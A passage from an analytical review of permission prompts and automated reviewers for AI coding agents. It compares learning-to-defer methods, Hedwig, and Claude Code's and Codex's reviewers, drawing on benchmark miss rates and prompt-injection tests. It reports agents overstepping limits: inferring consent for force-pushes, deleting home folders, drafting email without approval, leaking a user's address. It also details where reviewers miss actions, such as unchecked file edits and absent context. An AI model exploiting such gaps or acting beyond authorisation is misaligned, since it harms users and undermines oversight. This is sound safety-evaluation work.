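Turan's simulations also suggest that an attacker could exploit a reviewer's workload, which is another reason to keep routine prompts to a minimum.

### Budgeting a reviewer's attention

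Turan built on DeCCaF and FALCON, two methods from research on "learning to defer", in which a system learns which cases to decide itself and which to pass to a person.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a method for assigning cases to teams whose members can each handle a limited number. In the paper, the cases are bank account applications that may be fraudulent. One model estimates whether an application is fraudulent, and another estimates how likely each analyst is to judge it correctly. A third program then assigns a whole batch of cases at once without exceeding anyone's limit. The method also allows some errors to cost more than others. In the main setting, missing a fraud cost about 17 times as much as rejecting an honest applicant. Across tests with teams of nine simulated analysts,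 DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average.

The basic rule changes when review time is limited, because asking about one action may leave no time for another. Suppose ten actions each pass the threshold but the reviewer has time for only four. The system should ask about the four where review prevents the most harm per minute. In effect, the threshold rises and falls with the reviewer's workload.

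DeCCaF limits how much work an analyst gets but assumes that their accuracy stays the same until they reach the limit. FALCON, which Zhang and colleagues developed, counts the cases a person has handled and assumes that their accuracy rises briefly as they warm up, then falls along an S-shaped curve. Because giving the person a case now makes them less accurate later, FALCON learns by trial and error to plan over a whole session. It might handle a moderately hard case itself to keep the person fresh for a harder one.

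In tests with simulated reviewers, FALCON outperformed four other methods on four sets of images. On a standard set of everyday pictures, its accuracy averaged 74.0% over all possible levels of automation, compared with 71.0% for the best alternative. On slides of colon tissue, the gap was only 0.9 points. When the simulated reviewers hardly tired, dividing the work between person and model gave no clear advantage over using just one of them. FALCON treats every case as equally tiring and doesn't account for recovery during a session.

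A fixed curve may not fit someone who recovers after lunch or loses concentration earlier than usual. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, instead use the person's recent record of right and wrong answers. They cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Tired reviewers may therefore raise more false alarms as well as miss more dangers. In a dataset of simple image labels, Mou and colleagues also found nine people who passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points in the second half of a session.

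Their method outperformed standard ones that ignore time. The reviewers were again simulated, though some followed accuracy curves from real people. Using the method for permission prompts would be harder, because it requires information about whether the reviewer was right. If someone refuses a command, nobody may ever learn whether it would have done harm. Planting dangerous prompts could provide some of this information.

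When several agents rely on the same person, when one should ask also depends on what the others need. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that lack a piece of information, such as the latest acceptable delivery date for a purchase. Each agent can search old records, ask the person, or work on other parts of its task. The model has separate costs for interrupting the person, for the time the person takes to answer, and for each period that a task remains unfinished.

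Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed, so eventually it is better for the agent to ask. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the records contain the answer, and that each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 21% chance, and if that also fails, the third has a 14% chance.

An agent with other work to do may be better off asking sooner, because it can keep working while the person answers. It can also keep searching and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. No rule that ranks each agent's question separately is always best, so the three researchers designed a policy that estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, the policy's cost was on average within 0.07% of the optimum, and 18% to 31% lower than that of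 three standard rules.

These were requests for information, and in the model every answer is assumed to be correct, whether it comes from the person or from the records. That assumption is riskier for permissions. An agent that searches old messages for permission to delete a database could find permission that someone gave for a different database.

### Thresholds learned from a person's decisions

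Users could avoid choosing costs and probabilities if the system learned from their past decisions. Shukla, Feng and colleagues (2026) present a coding agent that does this in *Hedwig*. They first surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents. Eleven wanted to be consulted at key milestones, and another two only when something risky or unexpected happened.

Hedwig lets users set fixed limits, such as never writing to a certain folder, and enforces them outside the language model. It also saves softer guidance, such as a preference for reusing existing code, and shows the relevant parts to the model. A separate statistical model scores each proposed action using 13 features, including the size of the change, whether it affects security, and how often the user has approved or refused similar actions. The score determines what happens:

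- above 0.90, the action goes ahead without comment;
- between 0.20 and 0.90, it goes ahead but appears in a list for the user to inspect afterwards;
- below 0.20, Hedwig asks first.

Each new user decision adjusts the scores. Five approvals of changes to a file make Hedwig less likely to ask about that file, while three refusals make it more likely to ask. Users can also withdraw trust in one area without erasing what Hedwig has learned about others.

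The test of Hedwig covered only two programming tasks with 11 file changes, and the developers' past decisions were invented. For a cautious developer, another model judged that four of the changes required a question. Hedwig asked about all four, plus two unnecessary questions. Claude Code, with the developer's preferences written in an instruction file, asked about two of the four and asked no unnecessary questions. The comparison left out Claude Code's ordinary permission prompts. For a permissive developer, no questions were necessary, but Hedwig asked four and Claude Code asked none.

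It is also unclear whether Hedwig learned the developers' preferences correctly from these decisions. The paper defines a positive change in a feature's weight as making automatic approval more likely. Yet the weight on risk rose for the cautious developer, who had refused risky types of change, and fell for the permissive one. Other weights also changed and may have compensated, but a change in such a model's scores is not enough to show that it has learned a preference.

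*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* tested predictions against people's answers about hypothetical situations. The researchers asked 205 people what information an imaginary assistant could share with various tools. For each item, they could choose to share it always, share it this time, withhold it this time, or never share it. The prediction system combined a language model, which saw some of the person's earlier answers, with a model that identified people who had answered similarly.

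It predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. It would have shared 15.2% of the items that people wanted to withhold, and withheld 14.8% of those they were willing to share. When the researchers counted only its most confident predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but these covered only 25.9% of requests. A product that relied on those predictions alone would still ask the user about the other three-quarters of requests, and about one in 18 of its automatic decisions would be wrong.

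The accuracy is less impressive when compared with a system that always shares, which would be right 69% of the time because people chose to share in 69% of the test decisions. Without any of a person's earlier answers, the prediction system was right only 66.9% of the time. Answers about one to four earlier tasks raised its accuracy to 77.7%, so even a short history helps. Some sensitive information remained difficult to predict, with only 59.1% accuracy for payment details.

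The test also included only the "always" and "never" answers. It excluded more than half of all answers, in which people decided for one occasion and asked to be consulted again. People may have chosen those options because the right answer depended on details that would change. The 85.1% therefore covers only the cases people were most willing to decide in advance.

### Learning from careless approvals

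As with phone permissions, a system that accurately predicts someone's decisions will also reproduce their mistakes. In the data-sharing study, people agreed to share items they wrongly thought were necessary about 78% of the time. About nine in ten participants shared unnecessary information in at least 15% of the requests they saw. A system trained on those answers would overshare on their behalf, and the researchers would count its predictions as correct.

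A system should give an approval more weight when the reviewer checked the action carefully. Suppose someone approves 50 actions of the same type in a row, and the system has to decide whether that type is safe. If 10% of the actions were dangerous, a reviewer who catches 90% of dangerous actions would approve all 50 less than 1% of the time, so 50 straight approvals from that reviewer are strong evidence that fewer than 10% of such actions are dangerous. A reviewer who catches only 13.6% would approve all 50 about half the time, so the same approvals provide very little evidence.

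Hedwig's rule for reducing questions doesn't make this distinction. It treats approval of at least 90% of past actions as a sign that a developer wants fewer check-ins. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts on average, and a developer who approves at that rate would qualify whether or not they read the prompts. Hedwig also records how carefully developers review changes, and its fixed limits still apply, but nobody has tested with real users whether these safeguards are enough.

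The mistake can also become permanent. Once the system stops asking about a type of action, the person can no longer refuse it, so the system gets no evidence that it learned the wrong thing. Asking about a small random sample of these actions, such as one in 50, would provide some evidence, and someone who would otherwise have received 500 prompts would get ten. The sample would mainly reveal changes in preference, since a careless reviewer would probably approve those ten as well.

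A system would have better evidence if it looked beyond the click itself. It could give little weight to approvals that arrive too quickly for anyone to have read the prompt, and more to cases where the user later reversed a change or complained about it. It could also learn automatically from refusals but require the user's explicit choice before relaxing a limit. Mistaken refusals would then cause some unnecessary questions, but careless approvals could not gradually give the agent permission to delete a database.

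## Replacing the human approver with an automated reviewer

An automated reviewer checks each action against the user's request and a set of written rules. It doesn't learn from users' approvals, so careless approvals don't make it careless. Claude Code and Codex both offer such a reviewer, which eliminates nearly all permission prompts. It is harder to establish how many dangerous actions these reviewers miss. Published miss rates for Codex's reviewer alone range from 0.7% to 93%, largely because the tests define danger differently.

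### How Claude Code's reviewer decides

In automatic mode, Claude Code handles each proposed action in a fixed order, which Anthropic sets out in its documentation:

1. It looks for a standing rule that covers the action. It ignores rules broad enough to let the agent run any code, such as one that allows every Python command.
2. If no rule applies, it lets the agent read files and edit those in the working folder, apart from certain protected ones.
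3. It sends nearly everything else to the reviewer, which by default is the model Claude Sonnet 5. This is mainly shell commands and network requests.

The review has two stages. In the first, the model answers only yes or no and is instructed to block if in doubt. If it would block the action, it reads the same material again and reasons before giving a final decision. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage rarely runs.

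The reviewer reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's earlier tool calls. It doesn't get the agent's explanations, because Anthropic didn't want the agent to talk it into a bad decision. It also doesn't get the results of tool calls, since a web page or file could contain planted instructions. This means that if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent proposes to cancel job abc123, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it. Newer versions supply a few selected facts, such as whether a folder contains unsaved work that a command would discard.

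When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route, so a wrongful block usually leads to one retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Users can also clear many blocks by giving specific permission in the conversation. For example, permission to force-push (overwrite the shared history of some code) must name the branch. Each permission normally covers one action.

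### How Codex's reviewer decides

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes how a second Codex agent answers approval requests instead of a person. This agent reviews only requests to do what the sandbox doesn't allow, visit new websites, or call certain outside tools.

That second agent reads a condensed record of the session, including tool call results, which Claude Code's reviewer doesn't get. It can also look things up, though it rarely does. After a refusal, the first agent must find a materially safer alternative or stop and ask the user. The first agent's turn ends after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve that exact action for one retry, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse.

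Both products therefore leave many actions unreviewed, including most edits to project files. A catch rate measured only on reviewed actions doesn't account for any harm caused by unreviewed ones.

### What the second stage gains and loses

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for the first stage alone and for both stages together.

| | Wrongful blocks among 10,000 real actions | Misses among 52 real dangerous actions | Misses among 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
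|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage only reconsiders actions that the first would block, so it can reduce wrongful blocks but can't catch dangerous actions that the first missed. In 10,000 harmless actions, it prevents 810 wrongful blocks, but if ten dangerous actions are mixed in with those, it lets through about one more of them than the first stage would alone.

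Suppose a wrongful block does harm equivalent to losing 30 seconds of someone's time. The 810 blocks then add up to 6.75 hours, and the second stage is worthwhile if a missed action does less than about 6.5 hours' worth of harm on average. If only one dangerous action is mixed in, that threshold rises to about 65 hours. The second stage therefore makes sense for everyday programming, but a company whose agents work on live customer data might prefer the stricter first stage.

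The 17% is very uncertain because it is based on only 52 cases, nine of which the reviewer missed. The 95% interval is roughly 9% to 30%. (The 6.6% doesn't match any whole number out of 52, so it may be an average over several runs.) The interval also assumes that the 52 cases are typical. Anthropic took them from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they exclude anything that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first stage and to decide what the reviewer should read, so the miss rate may be higher on new cases.

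In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had approved the action. For example, it treated "Clean up the PR" as permission to force-push, which the user hadn't mentioned.

The wrongful block rate is much more precise. At 0.4% per action, a session with 26 such actions has a 10% chance of at least one wrongful block, so wrongful blocks alone could produce the refusals that Gusto saw in about 10% of its sessions.

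### OpenAI's 10,000 actions

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate Codex's reviewer with a snapshot in which 720 of 10,000 actions needed approval. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

The user therefore gets three questions instead of 720. If each one takes 20 seconds to review and the user then needs a minute to get back to other work, the questions take four minutes instead of 16 hours. The proportions vary with the work and with how much the sandbox allows.

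Trębacz and colleagues also report four measured rates:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Approval rate on real requests to leave the sandbox | 99.1% |
| Catch rate on synthetic overeager actions | 90.3% |
| Catch rate on synthetic prompt injections | 99.3% |
| Catch rate on hard cases from MonitoringBench, a test of monitoring | 96.1% |

The 99.1% approval rate comes from requests that users had already approved, so it shows how often the reviewer agreed with them. It measures convenience rather than safety, since a reviewer that approved every request would score 100%. If the users were always right, the remaining 0.9% is the wrongful block rate. If some of them approved requests without reading them, the reviewer may have repeated some of their mistakes, and a few of its refusals may have been correct.

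The catch rates measure safety, but mostly on artificial cases, because real traffic contains few dangerous actions. Real dangerous actions may be harder to catch. Anthropic's reviewer missed real overeager actions at three times the rate it missed synthetic data leaks, though these were also different kinds of action.

The 99.3% prompt-injection figure covers attacks that run code from elsewhere, steal secrets or upload files. It falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included. OpenAI says that the reviewer mostly allowed the extra cases because they weren't serious enough, and that its researchers often agreed. The MonitoringBench figure may also be too high, because a run counts as caught if the reviewer would refuse any action in it, even a harmless one.

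### The same commands, shown to people and to a model

Anthropic tested a later version of its reviewer on the dangerous commands it had shown to 1,053 paid testers. The reviewer blocked 937 of them (89%), while the testers refused 13.6%. Anthropic's figures imply this breakdown:

| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

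Requiring approval from both a tester and the model would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the model blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands that the model missed were probably harder for people to recognise too. A person and a model together therefore provide less protection than you would expect from their separate miss rates.

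The model's obvious advantage over a human is that its catch rate stayed the same however long the session lasted. But a reviewer can always catch more by blocking more, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless actions this version would have blocked in the same sessions. Anthropic also doesn't report how many different commands it used. If there were only 20, with small variations, we could learn a lot about the testers from the experiment but much less about the reviewer.

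It is also unclear whether 89% is an improvement on the 83% from March, because the cases were different and the earlier result was compatible with anything from about 70% to 91%. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, provided better evidence of progress by attacking the reviewer with synthetic cases. After Anthropic made changes in response, the miss rate on Apollo's cases fell from 12% to 7%. On the cases Anthropic had never had access to, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

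### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026, starting with those its safety systems had flagged from users who had agreed to let it use their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database.

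Harm of at least that severity, which the user hadn't explicitly requested, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic mode. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These percentages are shares of the sessions that the safety systems flagged, so they don't show which mode had more harmful sessions overall. Suppose people ran 100,000 sessions in each mode. If the systems flagged 500 manual sessions, 6.3% would be about 32 harmful ones. If they flagged 2,000 automatic sessions, perhaps because those ran longer, 2.4% would be 48. Automatic mode would then have more harmful sessions despite its lower percentage. It could just as well have fewer, and Anthropic doesn't publish the numbers needed to tell.

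Users also chose their own mode, since automatic mode was still optional, and they may have chosen different modes for different kinds of work. Under "manual approval", a person may not have seen the harmful command, because nearly half of active command-line users had a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Automatic mode suspends the broadest of those rules, so part of the gap may come from reviewing commands that nobody had reviewed before.

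The grading could also favour automatic mode. The reviewer's typical mistake in March was to infer consent the user hadn't given. If the grading model made the same mistake, it would record the harmful action as requested by the user, and the session would not count toward the 2.4%. Anthropic doesn't report having people check these grades. A fairer comparison would have people grade a random sample of all sessions without knowing the mode.

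The result is still some evidence, because the gap is large and automatic sessions probably contain more actions, each of which could do harm. But it doesn't show how much of the gap the reviewer caused.

### An 81% miss rate on ambiguous tasks

The first independent test gave a far worse result. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code's automatic mode on AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests to cancel computing jobs, restart services, or delete old files or code branches. Each simulated system contained both the items the user wanted to change and similar ones the agent had to leave alone, such as a colleague's job for the same ticket.

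The requests varied in how vague they were, how many things they covered and whether they concerned a test system or a live one. A user might name the exact job, ask the agent to "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812", or refer to "the stale jobs" for a range of tickets. An answer key listed what the agent was allowed to change. An action counted as a miss if it affected anything else and Claude Code let it run, even if the damage was minor.

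The agent attempted 253 changes. Of these, 142 went beyond what the answer key permitted, and 115 of those ran, for a miss rate of 81.0%. The reviewer never checked 51 of the 115 because they were edits to files in the project folder. The simulated systems kept their records in such files, and the agent often edited them directly when it couldn't find the usual command. These unchecked edits were partly a product of the setup, though some real projects do keep live settings in ordinary files. The reviewer missed 70.3% of the forbidden changes it did check and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones it checked.

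The reviewer was stricter on live systems than on test systems, both with actions it should have allowed and with those it should have blocked. The rate of wrongful blocks rose from 9.2% to 34.8%, while the rate of misses fell only from 88.1% to 74.7%. The reviewer seems to have responded more to how important the system looked than to who owned the job or file.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in November with newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and with Qwen Code, another coding agent. They counted only actions that reached a reviewer. They also set Codex to request approval for changes inside its sandbox, so its reviewer judged actions that might normally run without review.

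| | Misses | Wrongful blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

None of the three reviewers blocked forbidden actions significantly more often than permitted ones. With only 24 cases, Claude Code's true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 72%, so its 54% may not be a real improvement on the 70.3% from April.

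Yang and colleagues found that 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read, so most of these misses weren't ordinary failures of judgement. For example, the answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, even when the request didn't say whose files to delete. A careful person with the same information might also have approved the deletion, or stopped to ask.

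The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating which environment, owner and part of the software the agent could touch, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

| | Misses before | Misses after | Wrongful blocks before | Wrongful blocks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

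A better-informed reviewer made fewer errors of both kinds, whereas Anthropic's second stage reduced one kind but increased the other. More powerful models didn't have the same effect. With the original requests, a stronger OpenAI model missed 82 of the 84 forbidden Codex actions, while the usual model missed 77.

Showing reviewers the results of tool calls helped only when the rules were clear. When nine models took the same test, seeing the results left the miss rate at around 60% with the original requests, but cut it from 9% to 2% when the rules were stated. The drop was largest for cancelling jobs by number (60% to 4%), so this is where Anthropic's decision to withhold tool results raises the miss rate most.

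Codex's remaining misses were partly due to policy. In one run with the rules stated, its reviewer rated 76 of the 84 forbidden actions as poorly authorised. It blocked all 46 of these that it considered high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 it considered medium-risk, usually because the effect was small or reversible. That may be reasonable if the only aim is to prevent serious harm, but people might still object to less serious effects, such as the agent cancelling a colleague's job.

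Stating the rules helped the agents even more than it helped the reviewers. When the three agents redid all 128 tasks with the extra sentence, none proposed a forbidden action. The share of tasks that ended correctly rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. In Ji and colleagues' test, by comparison, turning on the automatic reviewer raised safe completion only from 29.7% to 32.8%. However, the researchers took their sentences from the answer key. Real users would have to think of the right limits themselves, which people in Yan's experiment found difficult.

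### Why the miss rates differ

The results for Claude Code look contradictory until we compare what each test counted.

| Test | What counted as a miss | Misses | Wrongful blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | Allowing a real action that went dangerously beyond the user's request | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, August | Allowing a clearly dangerous planted command | 11% | Not reported |
| Ji and colleagues, April | Letting the agent change anything outside the answer key | 81% | 20% |
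| Yang and colleagues, November | The same, for reviewed actions only | 54% | 37% |
| Yang and colleagues, rules stated | The same | 8% | 2% |

The reviewer is good at recognising commands that are dangerous in themselves but poor at inferring limits that nobody has stated. A developer who mostly works alone will probably see results closer to Anthropic's figures. Someone who often asks an agent to tidy up systems shared with colleagues will probably see results closer to AmPermBench's, although every request in that benchmark is a borderline case, unlike in real work.

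### Typical approval and careful approval

Anthropic warned in March that the automated reviewer may be worse than careful human approval. Its August result doesn't contradict this, because it concerned typical human approval of obviously dangerous actions. A person would need to catch more than 83% to 89% of dangerous actions to do better than the reviewer, and nobody has yet compared careful experts with the reviewer on the same cases.

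Even if such people exist, their extra care may not be worth the time. Suppose a careful person catches 95% of dangerous actions, the automated reviewer catches 89%, and one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. The person then catches one more dangerous action than the reviewer for about every 16,700 prompts. At 20 seconds per prompt, checking that many takes about 93 hours. If one prompt in 100 is dangerous, catching one more takes about nine hours.

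Manual review is worth the time when a mistake could destroy a company's main database, but not on a hobby project. Anthropic still recommends it for high-stakes changes to live systems. A standing rule can ask the user for approval before a few commands, such as publishing a site, while the model reviews the rest.

### The case for fixed limits

Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, objected in March that protections based on AI are "non-deterministic by nature", so they may not give the same answer every time. Yang and colleagues found such variation in Claude Code's reviewer. It judged the same 24 forbidden actions three times under the original requests and missed 13, then 10, then 16. Willison preferred a sandbox that restricts files and network connections by fixed rules.

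By August, Willison accepted that automatic mode was better than constantly asking people for approval. But he pointed out that it still missed 11% of the planted commands, and he worried more about prompt injection than about accidents. Anthropic had commissioned a prompt injection test from Trajectory Labs, which made 720 attempts to hijack an agent. None succeeded against three Claude models in automatic mode. Willison wanted more independent confirmation. He noted how good the leading models had become at getting through firewalls when they believed their instructions came from a credible source, which made him keener to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

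The zero is weaker evidence for the reviewer than it appears. Anthropic reports that only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against its latest models even without a reviewer. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time in Auto-review mode, so the sandbox and reviewer together stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The test left out the safeguards in each company's own browser tools, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

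A sandbox can prevent some accidents without a reviewer having to judge the command. In July, Willison quoted OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Most often, the user had turned off both the sandbox and the reviewer, and the agent had deleted the user's home folder by mistake while trying to set up a temporary one. A sandbox that blocked changes outside the project would have stopped these deletions, however reasonable the command looked.

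Fixed limits also have drawbacks. Anthropic calls sandboxes safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability and many tasks need the network. A sandbox also can't protect what is inside it, and if the agent's login can cancel both the user's jobs and a colleague's, the sandbox can't block only the colleague's. If the computing cluster limits each person's login to cancelling their own jobs, the agent can't cancel a colleague's, and no reviewer has to work out who owns job abc123.

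The sandbox and the reviewer work best on different actions. When a reviewer gets too many routine requests, OpenAI advises users to first allow the specific folders and commands they need in the sandbox, instead of making the reviewer more permissive. The reviewer then handles actions that fixed rules can't settle. For example, a rule can allow or forbid publishing a website, but a reviewer is needed to notice that a particular version of the site contains the payment system's password.

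## How products and organisations set their checkpoints

Claude Code and Codex can both combine a sandbox, an automated reviewer and questions to the user, but their defaults differ in which decisions go to each. Agents that browse the web or send messages vary even more.

### What the defaults allow

The Claude Code row below is based on Anthropic's documentation from late November 2026. The other rows rely mainly on Michael and Roesner, who tried five commercial agents in late May and early June.

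| Product and setting | Goes ahead without review | Needs a decision | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | Reading files and editing most files in the working folder | Most other commands and network requests | An automated reviewer, with a few exceptions |
| Codex, standard settings | Work inside the sandbox | Leaving the sandbox | The user, or an automated reviewer if the user turns it on |
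| ChatGPT, ordinary chat | Nothing that has a permission setting | Every action that has one | The user |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | Actions in its remote browser | Nothing the user can set | The user has no say |
| Claude chatbot, set to "Needs approval" | Some actions, such as drafting an email | The rest | The user |

In auto mode, Claude Code's reviewer normally lets an agent install the packages a project already lists and push code to the main branch of the current repository. The agent can also read a file of passwords and send each one to the service it belongs to. By default, the reviewer blocks running downloaded code, releasing software to live systems, merging a code change that no person has approved, and starting another agent with its safety checks off. The user can lift many of these blocks by naming the exact action, but Anthropic designed the reviewer never to approve sending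 code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

Salerno and colleagues note that GitHub's coding agent can push to a dedicated branch but not directly to the main one.

In auto mode, Claude Code still asks the user a few questions. It asks the first time an agent uses its file tools to read something outside the working folder, and the user can allow all later reads with one click. It also asks before a command that would delete something critical, such as the user's home folder. In a terminal, that prompt counts down for two minutes. If nobody responds, Claude Code refuses the command and the agent carries on. After three unanswered prompts, Claude Code refuses further deletions of this kind immediately, until the user sends a new message. These deletion prompts can therefore delay the agent for at most six minutes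 while the user is away, whereas an ordinary prompt could delay it all night.

Codex asks for approval less often because its sandbox rules decide most cases. When a user turns on its automated reviewer, OpenAI still sends one kind of request, permission to control another app on the computer, straight to the user. The reviewer's policy is to block sending private data to untrusted destinations, searching for login details, weakening security in a broad or lasting way, and destructive actions that risk irreversible damage.

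Michael and Roesner found that ChatGPT's approval settings differed sharply between modes. In ordinary chat, ChatGPT asked about every action covered by a permission, and they found no way to approve anything in advance. In agent mode, which controls a browser on a remote computer, they couldn't set any permissions, and ChatGPT opened Gmail without asking.

The Claude chatbot offered "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked" for each tool. With "Needs approval" selected, it created an email draft without asking. Its later explanation was that the request had implied permission. A draft does little harm because the user can delete it. The greater problem is that a setting called "Needs approval" let the chatbot act without approval, and users could prevent this only by turning off the tool entirely.

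Permissions could also be hard to revoke. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, kept its access to a folder whenever the user reopened an old session. Michael and Roesner found no way to remove that access within the app.

Agents that deal with strangers can do harm without accessing any files. Michael and Roesner cite a September 2026 report in *The Guardian* that Meta's agent Muse gave out a user's home address without permission and sent a buyer to his house. Neither a sandbox around the user's files nor a rule about deletion would have prevented that.

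### How Claude Code's default changed

In March 2026, Anthropic released auto mode as an optional preview, turned off by default in its desktop app. The default then changed in stages:

- On 14 August, auto mode became the starting mode for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic had stopped charging these customers for the reviewer's tokens a week earlier.
- In September, Enterprise customers and people using Claude through cloud providers still started in Manual mode, according to that month's copy of *Choose a permission mode*.
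- On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. This may have overtaken some of what Michael and Roesner saw in the chatbot and Cowork.
- By late November, auto mode was the starting mode on every plan for people using a recent version of Claude Code in a terminal or in VS Code, a popular code editor.

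Organisations with Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, still start in Manual mode. Automated scripts do too, and because nobody is present to approve actions, Claude Code blocks any that would need approval. People who had already chosen a different default keep it unless they agree to switch.

The change loosened control for people who used to answer every prompt and now see very few, but tightened it for those who used to skip all the checks and now get a reviewer if they accept the switch.

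Auto mode in Claude Code pauses and asks the user to approve an action after the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total. If the user approves, auto mode resumes, so the user may make only one decision before the reviewer takes over again. Users can't change either limit, and Anthropic doesn't explain why it chose them.

Mistaken blocks alone should rarely trigger this fallback in everyday work. At the 0.4% wrongful block rate that Anthropic measured in March, an agent would take about 5,000 harmless actions to reach 20 mistaken blocks. If mistakes were independent, the chance that any three consecutive harmless actions would all be blocked would be about one in 16 million. The rate was 37% on the ambiguous clean-up tasks that Yang and colleagues tested. At that rate, an agent would reach 20 mistaken blocks after only about 54 harmless actions, and the chance of blocking any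 three in a row would be 5%. The limits could therefore regularly interrupt someone who administers shared systems, even though they almost never interrupt a programmer.

### How users change the defaults

Many people had stopped answering most prompts before Anthropic changed the default. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing at least some shell commands to run without approval, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic says that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python. The second kind of rule is almost as broad as the first, because an interpreter will run whatever code the agent writes. If both figures are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, nearly everyone who wrote a rule had in effect allowed every command.

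About 62% of users had also bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands at some point, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed. A few heavy users could account for much of the 25% figure, since it counts sessions. It also doesn't measure how many sessions were unsafe, because Anthropic recommends bypassing the checks inside an isolated container and didn't state in the announcement how many users were working in one.

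These Claude Code users behaved very differently from the participants in Yan's experiment, who set 81% of their rules to "ask". Yan's participants wrote their rules before the work began, while the Claude Code users had probably just answered a long series of prompts. If so, their rules may reflect how tired they were of prompts more than which commands they considered safe.

The product also offers to reduce approval prompts when people are most likely to want fewer of them. In Manual mode, a prompt about a shell command can include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode". When someone approves a plan, the first option usually starts the work in auto mode. Pressing Shift+Tab out of habit can also do this, because the shortcut normally switches between modes but approves the plan when one is waiting for approval.

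### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. Among people with around 750 sessions, this rose to over 40% (Latent Space gave a higher figure of more than 50%). Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work an agent does from a user's message until it next stops.

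Anthropic infers that people supervise differently as they gain experience. New users approve each action beforehand, so they have little reason to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work, watch it, and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, people who use automatic approval may still be paying attention, and making them approve every action would add delay without necessarily making anyone safer.

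The same figures are compatible with weaker supervision. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that even experienced users leave the agent alone in more than 90% of turns. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. Each of their turns may also contain more actions to interrupt. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analysed about 400,000 sessions, found that a prompt from a novice set off about five actions and one from an expert about 12. If the turns of new and experienced users differ by as much, interruptions fall from about 1% of actions for new users to 0.75% for experienced ones. This comparison is rough because the later study rated people's knowledge of the task rather than their experience with Claude Code.

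Anthropic had Claude work out the reasons for a sample of 500,000 interruptions. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). These results don't suggest that people were mainly watching for danger, although some of the corrections may have prevented harm, and Anthropic doesn't count those separately. Interrupting also comes too late to stop an action that takes effect immediately, such as sending an email.

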